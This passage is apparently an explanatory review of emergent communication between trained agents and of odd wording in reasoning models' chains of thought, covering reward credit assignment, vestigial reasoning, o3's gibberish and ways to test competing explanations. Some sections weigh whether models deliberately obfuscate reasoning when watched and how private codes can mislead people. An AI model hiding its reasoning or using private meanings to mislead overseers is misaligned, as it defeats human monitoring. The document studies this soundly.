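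Good English and high task success can go together, as they did for the two senders that chose among captions generated by a frozen model. Training could change which of 20 proposed captions they sent, but not how the model wrote them. Both did better with people than the sender trained only to write captions.

Lazaridou and colleagues then tested for pragmatic drift in a setup that ruled out the other two kinds. The sender could only choose among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and accurate. When only the network that chose the caption learned alongside the receiver, success was 88 per cent with the receiver and 92 per cent with people. When training also updated both agents' image networks, success rose to 96 per cent with the receiver but fell to 88 per cent with people.

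In one round, the sender chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person would have had to guess, but the receiver picked the right picture. It had apparently learned to associate the sentence with something more specific, perhaps a yellow hat or a difference in brightness.

This suggests that departing from English sometimes helps agents do the task. If a sentence fits both pictures in English but identifies one of them in the private code, the same words carry more useful information. The result isn't conclusive, because updating the image networks may also have helped the agents see the pictures better, and the drop among people was small. Lazaridou and colleagues call pragmatic drift the most severe kind of drift. It is also hard to detect automatically, since a message can pass every test of fluency and accuracy and still mislead a person.

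Training with a fixed receiver that had learned from human captions helped some senders. When the senders played with people, the success rate rose from 69 to 75 per cent for the sender penalised for departing from English, but fell from 71 to 68 per cent for one that practised captions and the game at the same time.

### Several tasks with one receiver

The two-button game suggests another way to preserve English. Suppose a second task reverses the rule, so a triangle calls for blue and a square for red. Each task has its own sender, but the two senders share one receiver and start with the same habits. At first, their effects on the receiver cancel out, because a habit that favours the reversed code in one task favours English in the other.

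The receiver's habits still affect the senders. If r is 0.6, the receiver responds to "push red" by pushing red more often than not in both tasks, so each sender learns to send it when its own task calls for red. The receiver is then rewarded for following English with both senders. Jacob and colleagues prove that the receiver never drifts to the reversed code if r starts above ½, whatever the senders' shared starting point. In the earlier example, with s at 0.3, adding the second task would be enough to preserve English. The proof covers only this very simple kind of agent and game.

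The researchers also tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which a player builds and commands an army. The sender chose from 500 written instructions, such as an order to attack with a dragon, and the receiver controlled the units. Both first learned from games in which human partners played against programmed opponents. The researchers then trained them to win under either one set of rules or three sets that differed in how strong each unit was against the others.

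To test for drift, the researchers also paired the receivers with a sender trained only to imitate people. The win rates below are for games under the original rules, and the number of games is relative to the shortest training run.

| Receiver trained on | Number of games | Wins with its own sender | Wins with the imitating sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of rules | 1 | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| One set of rules | 3 | 86.9% | 59.2% |
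| Three sets of rules | 3 | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| Three sets of rules | 9 | 90.6% | 67.2% |

Receivers trained on three sets did better with the imitating sender at both levels of training per set. But they also did better with their own senders, so they may have been better players overall. It is more useful to compare receivers that played the same total number of games. When the imitating sender replaced their own, the win rate fell by about 28 points for the receiver trained on one set and by about 16 points for the one trained on three. The first receiver had apparently come to depend more on its own sender.

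The effect of this protection on the win rate depends on how training is measured. With equal practice under each set of rules, training on three sets raised the win rate in three of the four versions compared. With the same total number of games, it lowered the win rate under the original rules from 86.9 to 76.5 per cent, probably because the agents divided their practice among different games rather than because they kept the English meanings.

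A more direct test compared the units named in instructions with the units the receiver built. For each type of unit, the researchers calculated how often the receiver built something else, and added up the rates. The total was 2.98 after training on one set of rules and 1.98 after training on three, so drift became less common but didn't disappear.

Some of the remaining drift may have helped the agents win. Spearmen were slightly stronger than swordsmen overall, so a receiver that built spearmen when told to build swordsmen could do unexpectedly well. Jacob and colleagues suspect that this encouraged the meaning of "swordman" to shift. If so, the new meaning would earn more reward by correcting a poor order, without making the message any shorter.

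### Language models

The agents in these games were small networks, and the recent experiments with language models haven't reproduced the conditions that led to problems in 2017. Vaduguru and colleagues trained only the speaker in their 2025 picture game, and Carmeli and colleagues' models invented compact languages in 2026 when asked to, without training on reward.

Neither study shows whether two language models would drift from English if both learned from the same task reward. Jacob and colleagues' analysis gives some reason to expect less drift from models that already understand each other well. But Lazaridou and colleagues' agents developed private interpretations even when every message was a good English caption, so initial fluency may not prevent drift.

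## How reinforcement learning can reward accidental wording

Language models have developed strange wording after training on reward, but the best-known examples come from text that a model writes for itself. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. It rereads this text as it chooses each new word, so the working resembles a message to a later step. These examples can show how reward changes wording, but they are only indirect evidence about codes that two agents share, because the same network writes and reads the text and no partner has to learn what the words mean.

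Some of the strangest examples come from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes reasoning in which o3 used "watchers" for people who might be reading, and another passage that reads "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". "Watchers" could be the start of a shorthand, but the other passage is hard to explain as an efficient code, since half of its words are "illusions".

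### One reward for every word

Developers often train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem several times, the program marks each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In a common method called GRPO, the training program compares each attempt with the average for the group. Leaving out scaling factors and safeguards, the update follows

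Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄) Σₜ ∇ log P(wᵢₜ)

where Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, R̄ is the group's average reward, and P(wᵢₜ) is the probability that the model gave to the token at position t of that attempt. This is REINFORCE with the group's average as the baseline. The term in brackets is the same for every token in an attempt, so a stray word gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

Meta's report on a programming model, *CWM* (2025), describes training with eight attempts per problem. In maths and competitive programming, a correct attempt earned 1 and an incorrect one −1. Suppose four attempts are correct and four are wrong, which makes the average reward zero. A useless phrase that appears once in each of three correct attempts and in one wrong attempt gets three pushes up and one push down:

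3 × (+1) + 1 × (−1) = +2

The model therefore becomes more likely to write the phrase, although the phrase did nothing to solve the problem.

A phrase that has no connection with success and appears in four of the eight attempts gets a net push of +2 or more on about 24 per cent of such problems and −2 or less equally often. Its average push is zero. Chance alone can make a model's wording drift, but it doesn't favour useless phrases over time.

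Reinforcement learning consistently makes a phrase more likely only if the phrase tends to accompany success. 1a3orn describes how this could happen with a useless phrase. A model might reason well, repeat a word by accident, and still get the right answer. Training then makes both the good reasoning and the repetition more likely, so the model may repeat the word again the next time it reasons that way. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins a few games in red socks and keeps wearing them.

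A useless phrase can also survive after training stops reinforcing it. If it appears in all eight attempts, its four pushes up and four pushes down cancel out. They cancel whatever the share of correct attempts, because the differences from the average reward always add up to zero. Training then does not discourage the phrase unless some attempts happen to leave it out and do better.

### Reasoning that outlives its use

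Whole passages of working may persist in the same way. Biddulph (2025), in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, argues that a model can keep writing reasoning it no longer needs because similar text accompanied correct answers earlier in training. In Biddulph's example, a model approves or rejects loan applications and is rewarded for following a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. At first, some working may help the model reach the right decision. Later, the model may recognise the relevant detail as it answers, without needing to write about it, but the reward gives it no incentive to stop writing the working.

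Andy Arditi tested this for Biddulph by making a trained model give its recommendation immediately.

| Condition | Decisions that followed the hidden rule |
|---|---|
| Working first, then a recommendation | 99.5% |
| Immediate recommendation, original instructions | 73.6% |
| Immediate recommendation, instructions that no longer asked for working | 81.3% |

The model could evidently make most decisions without its working. Biddulph attributes the remaining errors to the unfamiliar format. Changing the instructions raised accuracy by almost eight percentage points, which suggests that the format mattered, but left it 18 points below normal. If guessing is right half the time, the model lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing. Some of the working may therefore have helped, and the experiment doesn't show which parts were useless.

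A related result in the same loan task supports the credit-assignment explanation more directly. Arditi and his co-authors tried different hidden rules and measured how often the model mentioned the relevant detail before and after training. The model tended to mention the detail more after training if mentioning it had correlated with correct decisions beforehand, and less if it had correlated with wrong ones.

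Biddulph illustrates the second case with a rule that approves only applicants whose net income is negative. An untrained model that mentions income will probably favour applicants with high incomes and get the decision wrong. It does better when it writes about something else in the application instead, such as a master's degree. Training then rewards it for writing about the degree, although the degree has nothing to do with the rule.

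### Six explanations and their tests

Credit assignment is only one possible source of odd wording. 1a3orn lists six, which can operate together, and suggests evidence that would help tell them apart.

| Possible cause | How the odd wording would arise | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A better language | The model gives words new meanings that help it think more efficiently | Removing the words hurts performance a great deal, and word frequencies follow the pattern found in human languages |
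| Spandrels | Useless words happen to accompany successful reasoning | Removing them hurts performance slightly or not at all, and they have little effect on the rest of the text |
| Context refresh | Filler pushes a repetitive train of thought further back, so the model can try something new | The filler comes in large blocks, removing it hurts somewhat, and models that can use tools write less of it |
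| Deliberate obfuscation | The model tries to hide its reasoning from people | Odd words are more common when someone is likely to be checking |
| Natural drift | Nothing in training keeps the wording close to human language | Penalising unusual language doesn't lower performance |
| Conflicting habits | Two routines that work separately interfere with each other | Odd words appear on unusual questions and don't increase much during training |

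1a3orn considers deliberate obfuscation unlikely, partly because o3 used the word "marinade" more in its reasoning on ordinary science puzzles than on puzzles about its own conduct, where a person might be expected to check. The word was 8,344 times as common as in human text on the science puzzles and 6,943 times as common on the conduct puzzles. If o3 had been using the word to hide something, the word should have been more common on the conduct puzzles.

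The frequency test for a better language is whether its words follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, which relates how common a word is to its rank in a list from most to least frequent. Random typing can also produce roughly this pattern, so finding it would not show that the odd words carry meaning.

Removing odd words is a better test, but a drop in performance is hard to interpret. A model trained on its own strange text may do worse simply because the edited text is unfamiliar. In a comment on 1a3orn's post, Arun Jose (Jozdien) proposed that odd words might play no part in the reasoning itself but still be slightly useful, because the model has come to depend on producing them. Removing them would then hurt performance somewhat, which would make a spandrel hard to distinguish from context refresh.

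1a3orn suggests that a word might first appear by accident, then earn reward because it breaks up repetitive reasoning, and later acquire a meaning. If so, tests of the same word at different stages of training could point to different reasons for its use.

### What developers report

Meta's *CWM* gives the clearest description of accidental reward, in a passage that a commenter on 1a3orn's post quotes. According to the passage, gibberish usually lowers reward and becomes less common at the start of training, but it can increase later, "when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced". This happened especially in software engineering tasks, where the model works through many steps with tools.

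This is what we would expect from the GRPO formula. In maths and competitive programming, the program that marked CWM's attempts checked the answer and a few points of format, but not the wording of the reasoning. A long attempt with dozens of actions also has more places for accidental text to appear and be rewarded along with everything else. However, Meta was reporting what it observed during training, and the quoted passage doesn't describe a comparison that could rule out other causes, such as the gibberish helping the model in some way.

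Accidental habits can also pass from one model to the next. Before CWM's final round of training, Meta's team filtered its successful attempts at software tasks for quality and used them to train an earlier version of the model. They repeated this three times, and the share of tasks that the retrained model solved rose from 30 to 43 per cent. The filter removed some bad habits that reinforcement learning had left in place, such as making mistakes when editing files. But if a filter checks only for success, any odd phrases in the attempts will become examples for the next model to copy.

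The Chinese company DeepSeek found that its reasoning model R1 tended to mix languages in its working, so it added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the working that were in the target language. This slightly reduced performance, according to a passage from DeepSeek's paper that a commenter on 1a3orn's post quotes.

The reduction in performance doesn't show that the mixed text was a better language. 1a3orn takes it as a sign that drift can't be the whole explanation, since undoing a change that makes no difference to the task shouldn't lower performance. But a model trained on a second reward may do slightly worse on the first, whatever the second one is for. The language reward may also have discouraged useful foreign terms or human shorthand along with any new code. Keeping to a human language doesn't always lower performance. When agents translated captions through English,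 a reward for fluent English raised their task score.

### Illegible text that came from the software

The most direct test of whether illegible reasoning is useful has turned out to be unreliable. Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) tested several models, including R1, on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. When Jose removed the illegible parts of R1's reasoning and had the model continue from the rest, its accuracy fell sharply. On its face, this suggests that the illegible text helped.

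In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist reran the main R1 experiment with a different company hosting the model and got quite different results. The questions, the code and the AI judge that scored the text were the same. Both companies also appear to have used the same reduced numerical precision, which can affect a model's output.

| | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
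| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

With the second host, no answer scored above 5 for illegibility, and the judge called the three that scored 5 "moderately legible". Error rates differed most on the questions where the original host's text had been least legible, with 78 per cent of the original host's answers wrong, compared with 48 per cent of the second host's. These questions were harder than average for both hosts, but the strange text clearly didn't help R1 do better than it did with readable text.

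nostalgebraist concluded that the original host had probably set up the model badly. Jose agreed that faulty setups had contaminated the results and that the paper's evidence didn't support some of its claims. Much of R1's worst gibberish therefore seems to have come from the software that ran the model, so neither reward nor a search for efficiency is needed to explain it.

Jose still noted that the models had made some use of their illegible text. Strange reasoning might help a model more than no reasoning, even if clear reasoning would have been better. But the removal test is flawed in R1's case because the original text came from a suspect setup and the edited text would have been unfamiliar to the model.

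Jose also tested whether more legible working went with more correct answers. Across 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, the two had very little correlation overall. Clearer working went with better answers on some questions and worse answers on others. This doesn't fit the idea that strange wording is generally either an improvement or a sign of failure, although the hosting problem may have affected these results too.

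Measuring legibility is difficult. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes trouble reproducing o3's kind of wording in open models and the limits of using an AI judge to detect it. Jose acknowledged that the judge in the 2025 paper sometimes gave high illegibility scores to text that was readable but hard to follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) use the more practical test of whether a weaker model can use a stronger one's reasoning, though a difficult proof could fail this test even if its wording were ordinary.

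### Training models to write strangely

If a limit on length makes models invent compact codes, researchers should be able to produce such a code by rewarding short reasoning. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes several attempts to do this with two small models trained to imitate R1. The researchers gave the larger model, which had 7 billion parameters, maths problems and a token budget, and rewarded it for correct answers whose length was close to the budget.

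In a short run that mixed budgets of 10 and 500 tokens, the model learned to answer the 10-token problems in about 270 tokens, with 86.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 88.8 per cent on the 500-token problems. Its working was shorter but still normal English. In a longer run with a budget of 50 tokens, it learned to use exactly 50 tokens and mostly stopped doing useful calculations. When the researchers lowered the budget gradually, responses shrank to about 180 tokens, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80 per cent to 47 per cent.

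The researchers found no good examples of compressed reasoning that was both illegible and useful. The models may have been too small to invent any, and the reward also penalized answers shorter than the budget. Still, the results show that pressure on length can simply make a model reason less, much as a fixed penalty per symbol stopped many small networks from communicating.

Randomness produced strange text more easily. A model's sampling temperature controls how often it picks unlikely words. At a temperature of 1.5, and with a bonus for unpredictable text, the smaller model kept its accuracy on school maths problems while mixing foreign words and bits of code into its answers. At 1.3, or without the bonus, it wrote little or no gibberish on these problems. In a typical example, all the arithmetic was in plain English with nonsense in between, so the model seems to have learned to ignore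 the nonsense. Some of the same odd tokens appeared in separate training runs, which suggests the starting model made certain accidents more likely than others.

The researchers also rewarded models for moving away from their original behaviour. Models often solved the problem normally and then added long strings of repeated symbols, although they could have earned the reward by developing a private code. At a low sampling temperature, their output often stayed readable throughout, despite the same reward.

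A commenter called williawa got strange wording by training a model to write more. The model had 4 billion parameters and was learning to forecast events, but its written reasoning kept getting shorter because the task was too hard for reasoning to help. williawa then penalised reasoning that fell outside a set range of lengths. With a target of 600 tokens, plus or minus 400, the text stayed normal. At around 1,000 tokens it became strange, and at around 1,600 it was complete nonsense. williawa had deleted the logs and wasn't running a controlled study, but the report is a useful counterexample to the idea that odd wording is a sign of compression. The model was apparently filling space, as small networks do when they pad their messages.

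### Whether length penalties remove useless text

A penalty on length should in principle work against accidental wording, because a useless phrase then lowers the reward. In the example with eight attempts, if the phrase lowers the reward by 0.02 each time it appears, the net push falls only from +2 to +1.96. Luck therefore matters far more than the penalty in any one group. Over thousands of problems, though, the effects of luck tend to cancel out while the penalty adds up. The penalty could then remove a phrase that has no connection with success, but it might not remove one that regularly accompanies good reasoning.

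A commenter on Biddulph's post guessed that a length penalty would eliminate most useless reasoning, and Biddulph agreed that it probably would. Biddulph also suggests that even without an explicit penalty, a model may learn to leave out words such as "the" and "is", because an attempt that runs out of space or time gets no reward. This pressure might not remove useless passages of reasoning if they are rarely long enough to make an attempt fail.

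CWM's training gives a mixed picture. In its maths and coding tasks, Meta reduced the reward for correct answers that went over a threshold, δ. For a response of L tokens above that threshold, the reward was

1 − 2(L − δ)/(64,000 − δ)

At the start, δ was about 8,000, so a correct answer of 36,000 tokens earned 0, halfway between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer. The threshold then rose until the penalty disappeared after 10,000 training steps. Gibberish was most noticeable in software engineering, but Meta does not describe using this penalty for software engineering tasks. That fits the idea that training rewarded gibberish by accident better than the idea that the model was compressing its text, although the tasks differed in many other ways.

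### Human shorthand or drifting meanings

In 2026, researchers argued online over how much of this wording is new. One side held that most of what looks like a new language is human shorthand that models learned from their original training text. Its main example was DeepSeek V3.2, whose developers used both a length penalty and a reward for consistent language. In long stretches of reasoning, this model drops verbs and spaces, abbreviates names and occasionally switches to Chinese, all of which looks like compression.

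However, the abbreviations often save no tokens. On a puzzle about animals, V3.2 shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". Each full word is one token and each abbreviation is two, even though the abbreviations have fewer letters. A passage that took 92 tokens with the abbreviations took 89 with the words written out. A model that had invented its own code to save tokens should have avoided these abbreviations, but a model imitating people's notes would probably use them, because people shorten words to save letters.

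A second clue is that a few of the Chinese words contain a wrong character that sounds like the right one. People who type Chinese by sound easily make this mistake, but a model doesn't type, so it probably copied the mistake from human text.

These examples are good evidence that the shorthand came from people. The length penalty may still have led the model to use it more often, since leaving out verbs saves tokens even if "Dg" doesn't. A penalty could therefore make an existing style more common without creating a new code.

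The other side argued that the meanings of words drift by default when training rewards only the answer, and that compression is also likely because developers commonly penalise length. It didn't claim that models invent whole languages. It pointed out that words like "marinade" are very common in o3's working, even on ordinary science questions, so they can't be cherry-picked oddities. It also cited terms whose meanings changed during o3's training.

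This side also reported that o3 already used words in unusual ways before its safety training, but seldom repeated them in long nonsensical strings. The strings seem to have become common afterwards, when OpenAI trained the model to imitate examples of written reasoning. If so, the most famous gibberish may be a by-product of imitation rather than accidental reward, and reinforcement learning may be responsible mainly for the shifts in meaning.

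Sceptics replied that no other company's models write as strangely as o3 did, including several that are more capable. If rewarding only the answer normally made wording drift that far, other developers should have seen the same result. OpenAI's later models don't count as separate evidence if they learned from o3's written reasoning, which outsiders suspect but can't confirm. Those who expect drift answered that the other companies may have trained their models to write clearly, so their readable text doesn't show what would happen without such training.

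This disagreement is hard to settle by studying finished models, because companies rarely disclose how they trained the models' written reasoning. Without that information, the drift explanation can fit almost any result, since readable text might reflect undisclosed training that corrected the drift. The sceptical explanation has a similar weakness if its supporters can blame every strange example on a training mistake.

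Newer models don't always reason in more conventional language. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI in 2026, found that 0.55 per cent of the tokens in its reasoning were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016 per cent for GPT-5. Many of the foreign words made sense as replacements for English ones, which is consistent with either useful shorthand or harmless drift. But they were more common when the reasoning had broken down into repetitive loops, where an efficient code would be least expected.

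## Experiments that can tell the explanations apart

Researchers control all of a small network's training, unlike that of a finished language model, so they can change one possible cause at a time and see whether the code changes. Such an experiment can tell the explanations apart only if they predict different results, and they often predict the same ones.

### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below apply to a feature of a code that needs explaining, such as short messages, little surplus information or odd wording. They follow from the definitions of the four explanations, not from experimental findings, and each assumes that one explanation is the only cause.

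| Change | Efficiency pressure | Channel cost | Drift | By-product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Change the price of messages | Agents send little surplus information even at a price of zero | Agents economise only when messages have a price | The price stops changes that cost something, and the rest continue at random | The feature appears at a price of zero and fades if it costs enough |
| (b) Delete or replace symbols | Most changes cause errors | Most changes cause errors at a high price, few at zero | Changes cause errors until the receiver learns the new wording | Deletions do little harm once the receiver is used to them |
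| (c) Change the training algorithm or the receiver's design | Surplus stays low as long as the channel is discrete | The price has a similar effect in every version | Codes differ, but in no consistent direction | The feature appears in some versions and not in others |
| (d) Repeat training from new random starts | Different symbols, equally little surplus | Different symbols, similar lengths | Whatever the reward ignores varies from run to run | The feature recurs if the network's design causes it, and varies if an accident does |
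| (e) Swap partners | Strangers fail at first but learn quickly | Strangers fail at first | Strangers fail at first | Strangers fail at first, and the feature may go if it suited only one receiver |
| (f) Force a readable code | Agents do worse if the readable code carries more information | Reward falls by the price of any extra symbols | Reward stays the same | Reward stays the same or rises |

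Swapping partners is the least informative experiment, because agents that have never trained together will usually fail at first, whether their codes are efficient or by-products of training. Measuring how fast a new agent learns the code is more useful, although a code can be easy to learn without being compact.

Experiments without a penalty on message length distinguish the explanations better than experiments with one. Training favors whatever raises the reward, so a suitable penalty should shorten messages under any of the explanations, provided the agents can still learn.

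Deleting symbols from a message can reveal padding, as it did with the long messages of small networks. It can't distinguish an efficient word from one whose meaning has drifted, because the receiver depends on both. When the translating agents used "punk" for "child", removing "punk" would have caused an error even though it was no better than "child".

Forcing agents to use a readable code has two weaknesses as a test. If the reward stays the same, the result fits drift and by-products equally well, and it also fits channel cost when messages carry no penalty. 1a3orn's six-cause typology has the same overlap, because penalizing odd wording wouldn't lower performance whether the cause was useless habits or natural drift. If the reward falls, the constraint may have disturbed training, as may have happened with DeepSeek's language-consistency reward.

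The most informative experiments set the penalty on communication to zero, vary the learning algorithm and the receiver, and repeat training many times. Even these can mislead if researchers measure the wrong thing.

### Messages that the receiver ignores

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish two conditions for communication: positive signalling, in which an agent's messages depend statistically on what it sees or does, and positive listening, in which a message changes what the other agent does. They found that most measures in use tested only for positive signalling.

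To show why this matters, they trained pairs of agents on games in which each agent chose one of two, four or eight actions. Both agents could see a table of payoffs, which gave each agent's score for every combination of actions and changed at random every round. Before acting, each agent sent one symbol to the other, with no penalty to its score.

The researchers measured signalling by speaker consistency, the information that an agent's message carries about its own next action:

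SC = Σ p(a,m) log[p(a,m) / (p(a) p(m))]

Here p(a,m) is how often message m and action a occur together, and the sum runs over all messages and actions. The value is zero if messages and actions are statistically independent. It was 0.016 or less with randomly chosen messages, but far higher for the trained agents. In a sample game, one agent clearly signalled what it was about to do.

The agents appeared to be communicating. The researchers then trained new pairs with a scrambled channel, which replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. Speaker consistency barely changed, even though nothing an agent sent could affect its partner.

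| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| No training of the message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The agents' average reward hardly changed either. In the game with four actions it was 1.63 with normal messages and 1.60 with scrambled ones.

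Messages correlated with actions because each agent used the same internal layers to choose both. Training made those layers produce different internal states for inputs that called for different actions, and the message was computed from the same states. Messages therefore varied with actions even when the message output kept its random starting weights. When separate networks chose the actions and messages, the correlation almost disappeared. This makes it a by-product, though anyone who looked only at the messages would have taken it for a code.

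Lowe and colleagues recommend measuring the causal influence of communication. The experimenter changes the message, holds everything else in the round fixed and calculates how much the other agent's choice of action changes. The influence was within 2 per cent of the lowest possible value in 89 per cent of test games with two actions and in 99.9 per cent of those with eight. The agents didn't need the messages, because they could predict each other's actions about as well from the payoffs alone.

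This exact trap requires agents that both send messages and act, so it doesn't arise in the basic signalling game. But the shuffling test showed something similar in Guess Number when the receiver could see the whole number.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and miss real communication. Suppose the sender sees two binary digits, the receiver sees only the second, and the sender transmits 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. If both digits are random, the message alone gives no information about the first digit, so a tally of messages against the receiver's answers would show no relation. Yet the receiver can always work out the first digit by combining the message with the second. Lowe and colleagues give a comparable case for a measure called instantaneous coordination, which averages over rounds in the same way. A test for listening therefore has to hold the receiver's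 information fixed.

Cutting the channel after training is an unreliable test. Neural networks often fail on unfamiliar input, so a receiver may fail when its messages suddenly become zeros, even if those messages never carried any information. Lowe and colleagues suggest training separate agents without a channel from the start. But Lazaridou and Baroni point out that a channel also adds capacity to the network, which might help the agents learn even if they don't communicate. Scrambling the messages throughout training avoids both problems, because the network stays the same size and never receives unfamiliar messages.

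*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak demand. Meeting it doesn't show that a code is sensible or economical. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues write in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* that agents can solve a task almost perfectly with counterintuitive strategies.

### What random change looks like

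Even when the receiver uses the messages, a trend in them may be due to chance. To test this, researchers need a null model, an account of what would happen if nothing favoured one form over another.

A standard null model comes from population genetics, where it describes how variants of a gene spread. Applied to words, the Wright–Fisher model assumes that people use a word N times in each generation and copy each use from a random use in the previous one. If n uses currently have a new form, the probability that any use in the next generation has it is

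q = n(1 + s) / [n(1 + s) + (N − n)]

The number s is the strength of selection. When s is zero, the new form's expected share stays the same from one generation to the next, but its actual share changes at random. These random changes alone eventually remove every form except one, because a form whose share reaches zero can't return.

In the model without selection, the chance that two randomly chosen uses have different forms is multiplied by 1 − 1/N each generation, so with N at 100 it halves in about 69 generations. Variety falls even though nobody prefers less of it, much as entropy fell in Boldt and Mortensen's environment where the agents had nothing to communicate. A shrinking vocabulary is therefore evidence of pressure for efficiency only if it shrinks faster or more selectively than it would from chance and training noise.

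Ahern, Newberry and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary forces in language change*, an early version of a paper that *Nature* published in 2017, used this null model on the history of English. They compared regular and irregular past tenses of 36 verbs, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", in American texts from 1810 to 2009. Their method, the Frequency Increment Test, rescales each change in a form's share:

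Y = (v₂ − v₁) / √[2v₁(1 − v₁)(t₂ − t₁)]

Here v₁ and v₂ are the form's shares at times t₁ and t₂. The rescaling is necessary because drift produces larger changes when the share is near one half and when more time has passed. Under drift, the rescaled changes should average about zero, which a t-test can check.

Suppose a form's share rises from 20 to 60 per cent in four equal periods. If it goes through 30, 40 and 50 per cent, the rescaled changes are all close to 0.15, and the t-test gives a value of about 19, far above the 3.2 needed to reject drift, or chance, as the explanation. If it goes through 45, 30 and 65 per cent instead, the value is about 0.9, so the test can't reject drift even though the overall rise is the same.

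Ahern and colleagues could reject drift for six of the 36 verbs at the usual 5 per cent threshold. In four of those six, the irregular form was replacing the regular one, as with "snuck" and "sneaked", although linguists generally expect verbs to become more regular. Drift was enough to explain other changes that look just as purposeful, such as "spilt" to "spilled". They also showed that purely random change can produce a smooth S-shaped curve once researchers group the data into periods, although linguists had often accepted such curves as evidence of selection.

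Grouping the years into periods is also the test's main weakness. Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, repeated the analysis with 13 ways of dividing the years. With most of them, the test still flagged only three to seven verbs, so the broad conclusion held, but the verbs weren't always the same. "Sneak" showed selection in almost every division when the periods varied in length, but never when their length was fixed.

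In simulations where Karjus and colleagues knew the true strength of selection, grouping made the test detect selection too often when there was none. With ten periods and s at 0.1, the test also missed very strong selection more than 90 per cent of the time, because the change was over so quickly that most of the series was flat. When selection favours a form and then its rival, the form's rise and fall also looks like drift. *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (2023) is an example of later work on the problem.

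Some of this applies to training runs. A researcher can read a sender's exact probabilities after any update, so doesn't need to group sparse texts into periods. But successive updates aren't independent. The Adam optimiser, which Kharitonov and colleagues used, carries part of each adjustment over to the next, so a single random push can look like a steady trend. Networks also tend to change fast and then settle, and the test misses strong selection when they do.

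Symbols are interchangeable before training, so changes in any one symbol's share of use will look like drift even if the agents are under strong pressure to use fewer symbols overall. The test should instead track a property that an explanation makes predictions about, such as message length or surplus information.

Researchers can also rerun a period of training, which they can't do with history. They could copy the translating agents just before "punk" began to replace "child" and continue training 20 times, with the examples in a different random order each time. If "punk" took over in 18 of the 20 runs, something was favouring it. If a different word took over each time, or none did, drift would be the better explanation. Even if "punk" took over consistently, that could still be a by-product of habits the copied agents already had, so the experiment would also need agents trained from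 new random starts.

### What happens to the runs that fail

Many of the best-known results describe only agents that learned to communicate. Kharitonov and colleagues, Chaabouni and colleagues, and Rita and colleagues all excluded runs that fell below accuracy thresholds of 97 to 99 per cent from their main analyses.

Analysing only the pairs of agents that succeed is reasonable, since a code that doesn't work is hardly a language. But it can create a pattern that training never produced. Suppose 50 pairs start with compact codes and 50 with wasteful ones, and no pair ever changes its code. If 80 per cent of the compact pairs succeed and 20 per cent of the wasteful ones do, the successful group contains 40 compact codes and 10 wasteful ones. A researcher who saw only that group would find that four-fifths of the codes were compact and might conclude that the agents had simplified them.

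The bias from leaving out failed runs is worse when an experiment varies the penalty on message length, because the penalty also affects which runs fail. If it mainly stops pairs of agents with long messages from learning, the pairs that succeed will have shorter messages even if no pair shortened its messages. Tracking each pair through training, or reporting results for all runs, would show whether this had happened.

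The success rates that Kharitonov and colleagues report are also hard to interpret. For each version of Guess Number and each vocabulary size, the settings they list for REINFORCE make 72 combinations, each with four random starts. A success rate of about 20 per cent could mean that a few combinations nearly always worked, in which case we can learn little about the codes from the failures. It could also mean that every combination worked one time in five, in which case the failures could hide a strong selection effect. The published averages combine settings and random starts, so they don't show how much codes vary by chance alone.

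The comparison between training methods has a similar problem. Agents trained with Gumbel-Softmax updated their weights after every 8 rounds, and those trained with REINFORCE after every 2,048. The REINFORCE networks also had layers three times as large, and they received the full penalty for any wrong answer, whereas the Gumbel-Softmax networks were scored digit by digit. Boldt and Mortensen found that collecting more rounds before each update raises entropy, so batch size alone could affect the result. These choices make it hard to attribute differences in the results to the training methods, though they don't weaken the finding that entropy stayed low under every method.

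### A proposed factorial experiment

A factorial experiment tests every combination of several changes, which shows what each change does and whether its effect depends on the others. Rita and colleagues came close to this when they changed the penalty on message length and the receiver, separately and together, but they used only one training algorithm and left out runs where communicating gave the agents no benefit.

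The proposed experiment below uses a version of Guess Number with variable-length messages, and all its numbers are illustrative. The sender sees a number from 0 to 255 as eight binary digits. The receiver sees only the last four digits, so it needs the other 4 bits from the sender. The sender has four symbols and an end marker, and can write up to 20 symbols, including the marker.

The shortest successful code has 16 messages. One is the marker alone, four have one symbol before the marker, and 11 have two, so the average length is 2.625 symbols, counting the marker. A code with a separate message for each of the 256 numbers would average at least 4.56 symbols. An untrained sender that picked all five symbols equally often would average about 4.9.

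The experiment changes three things:

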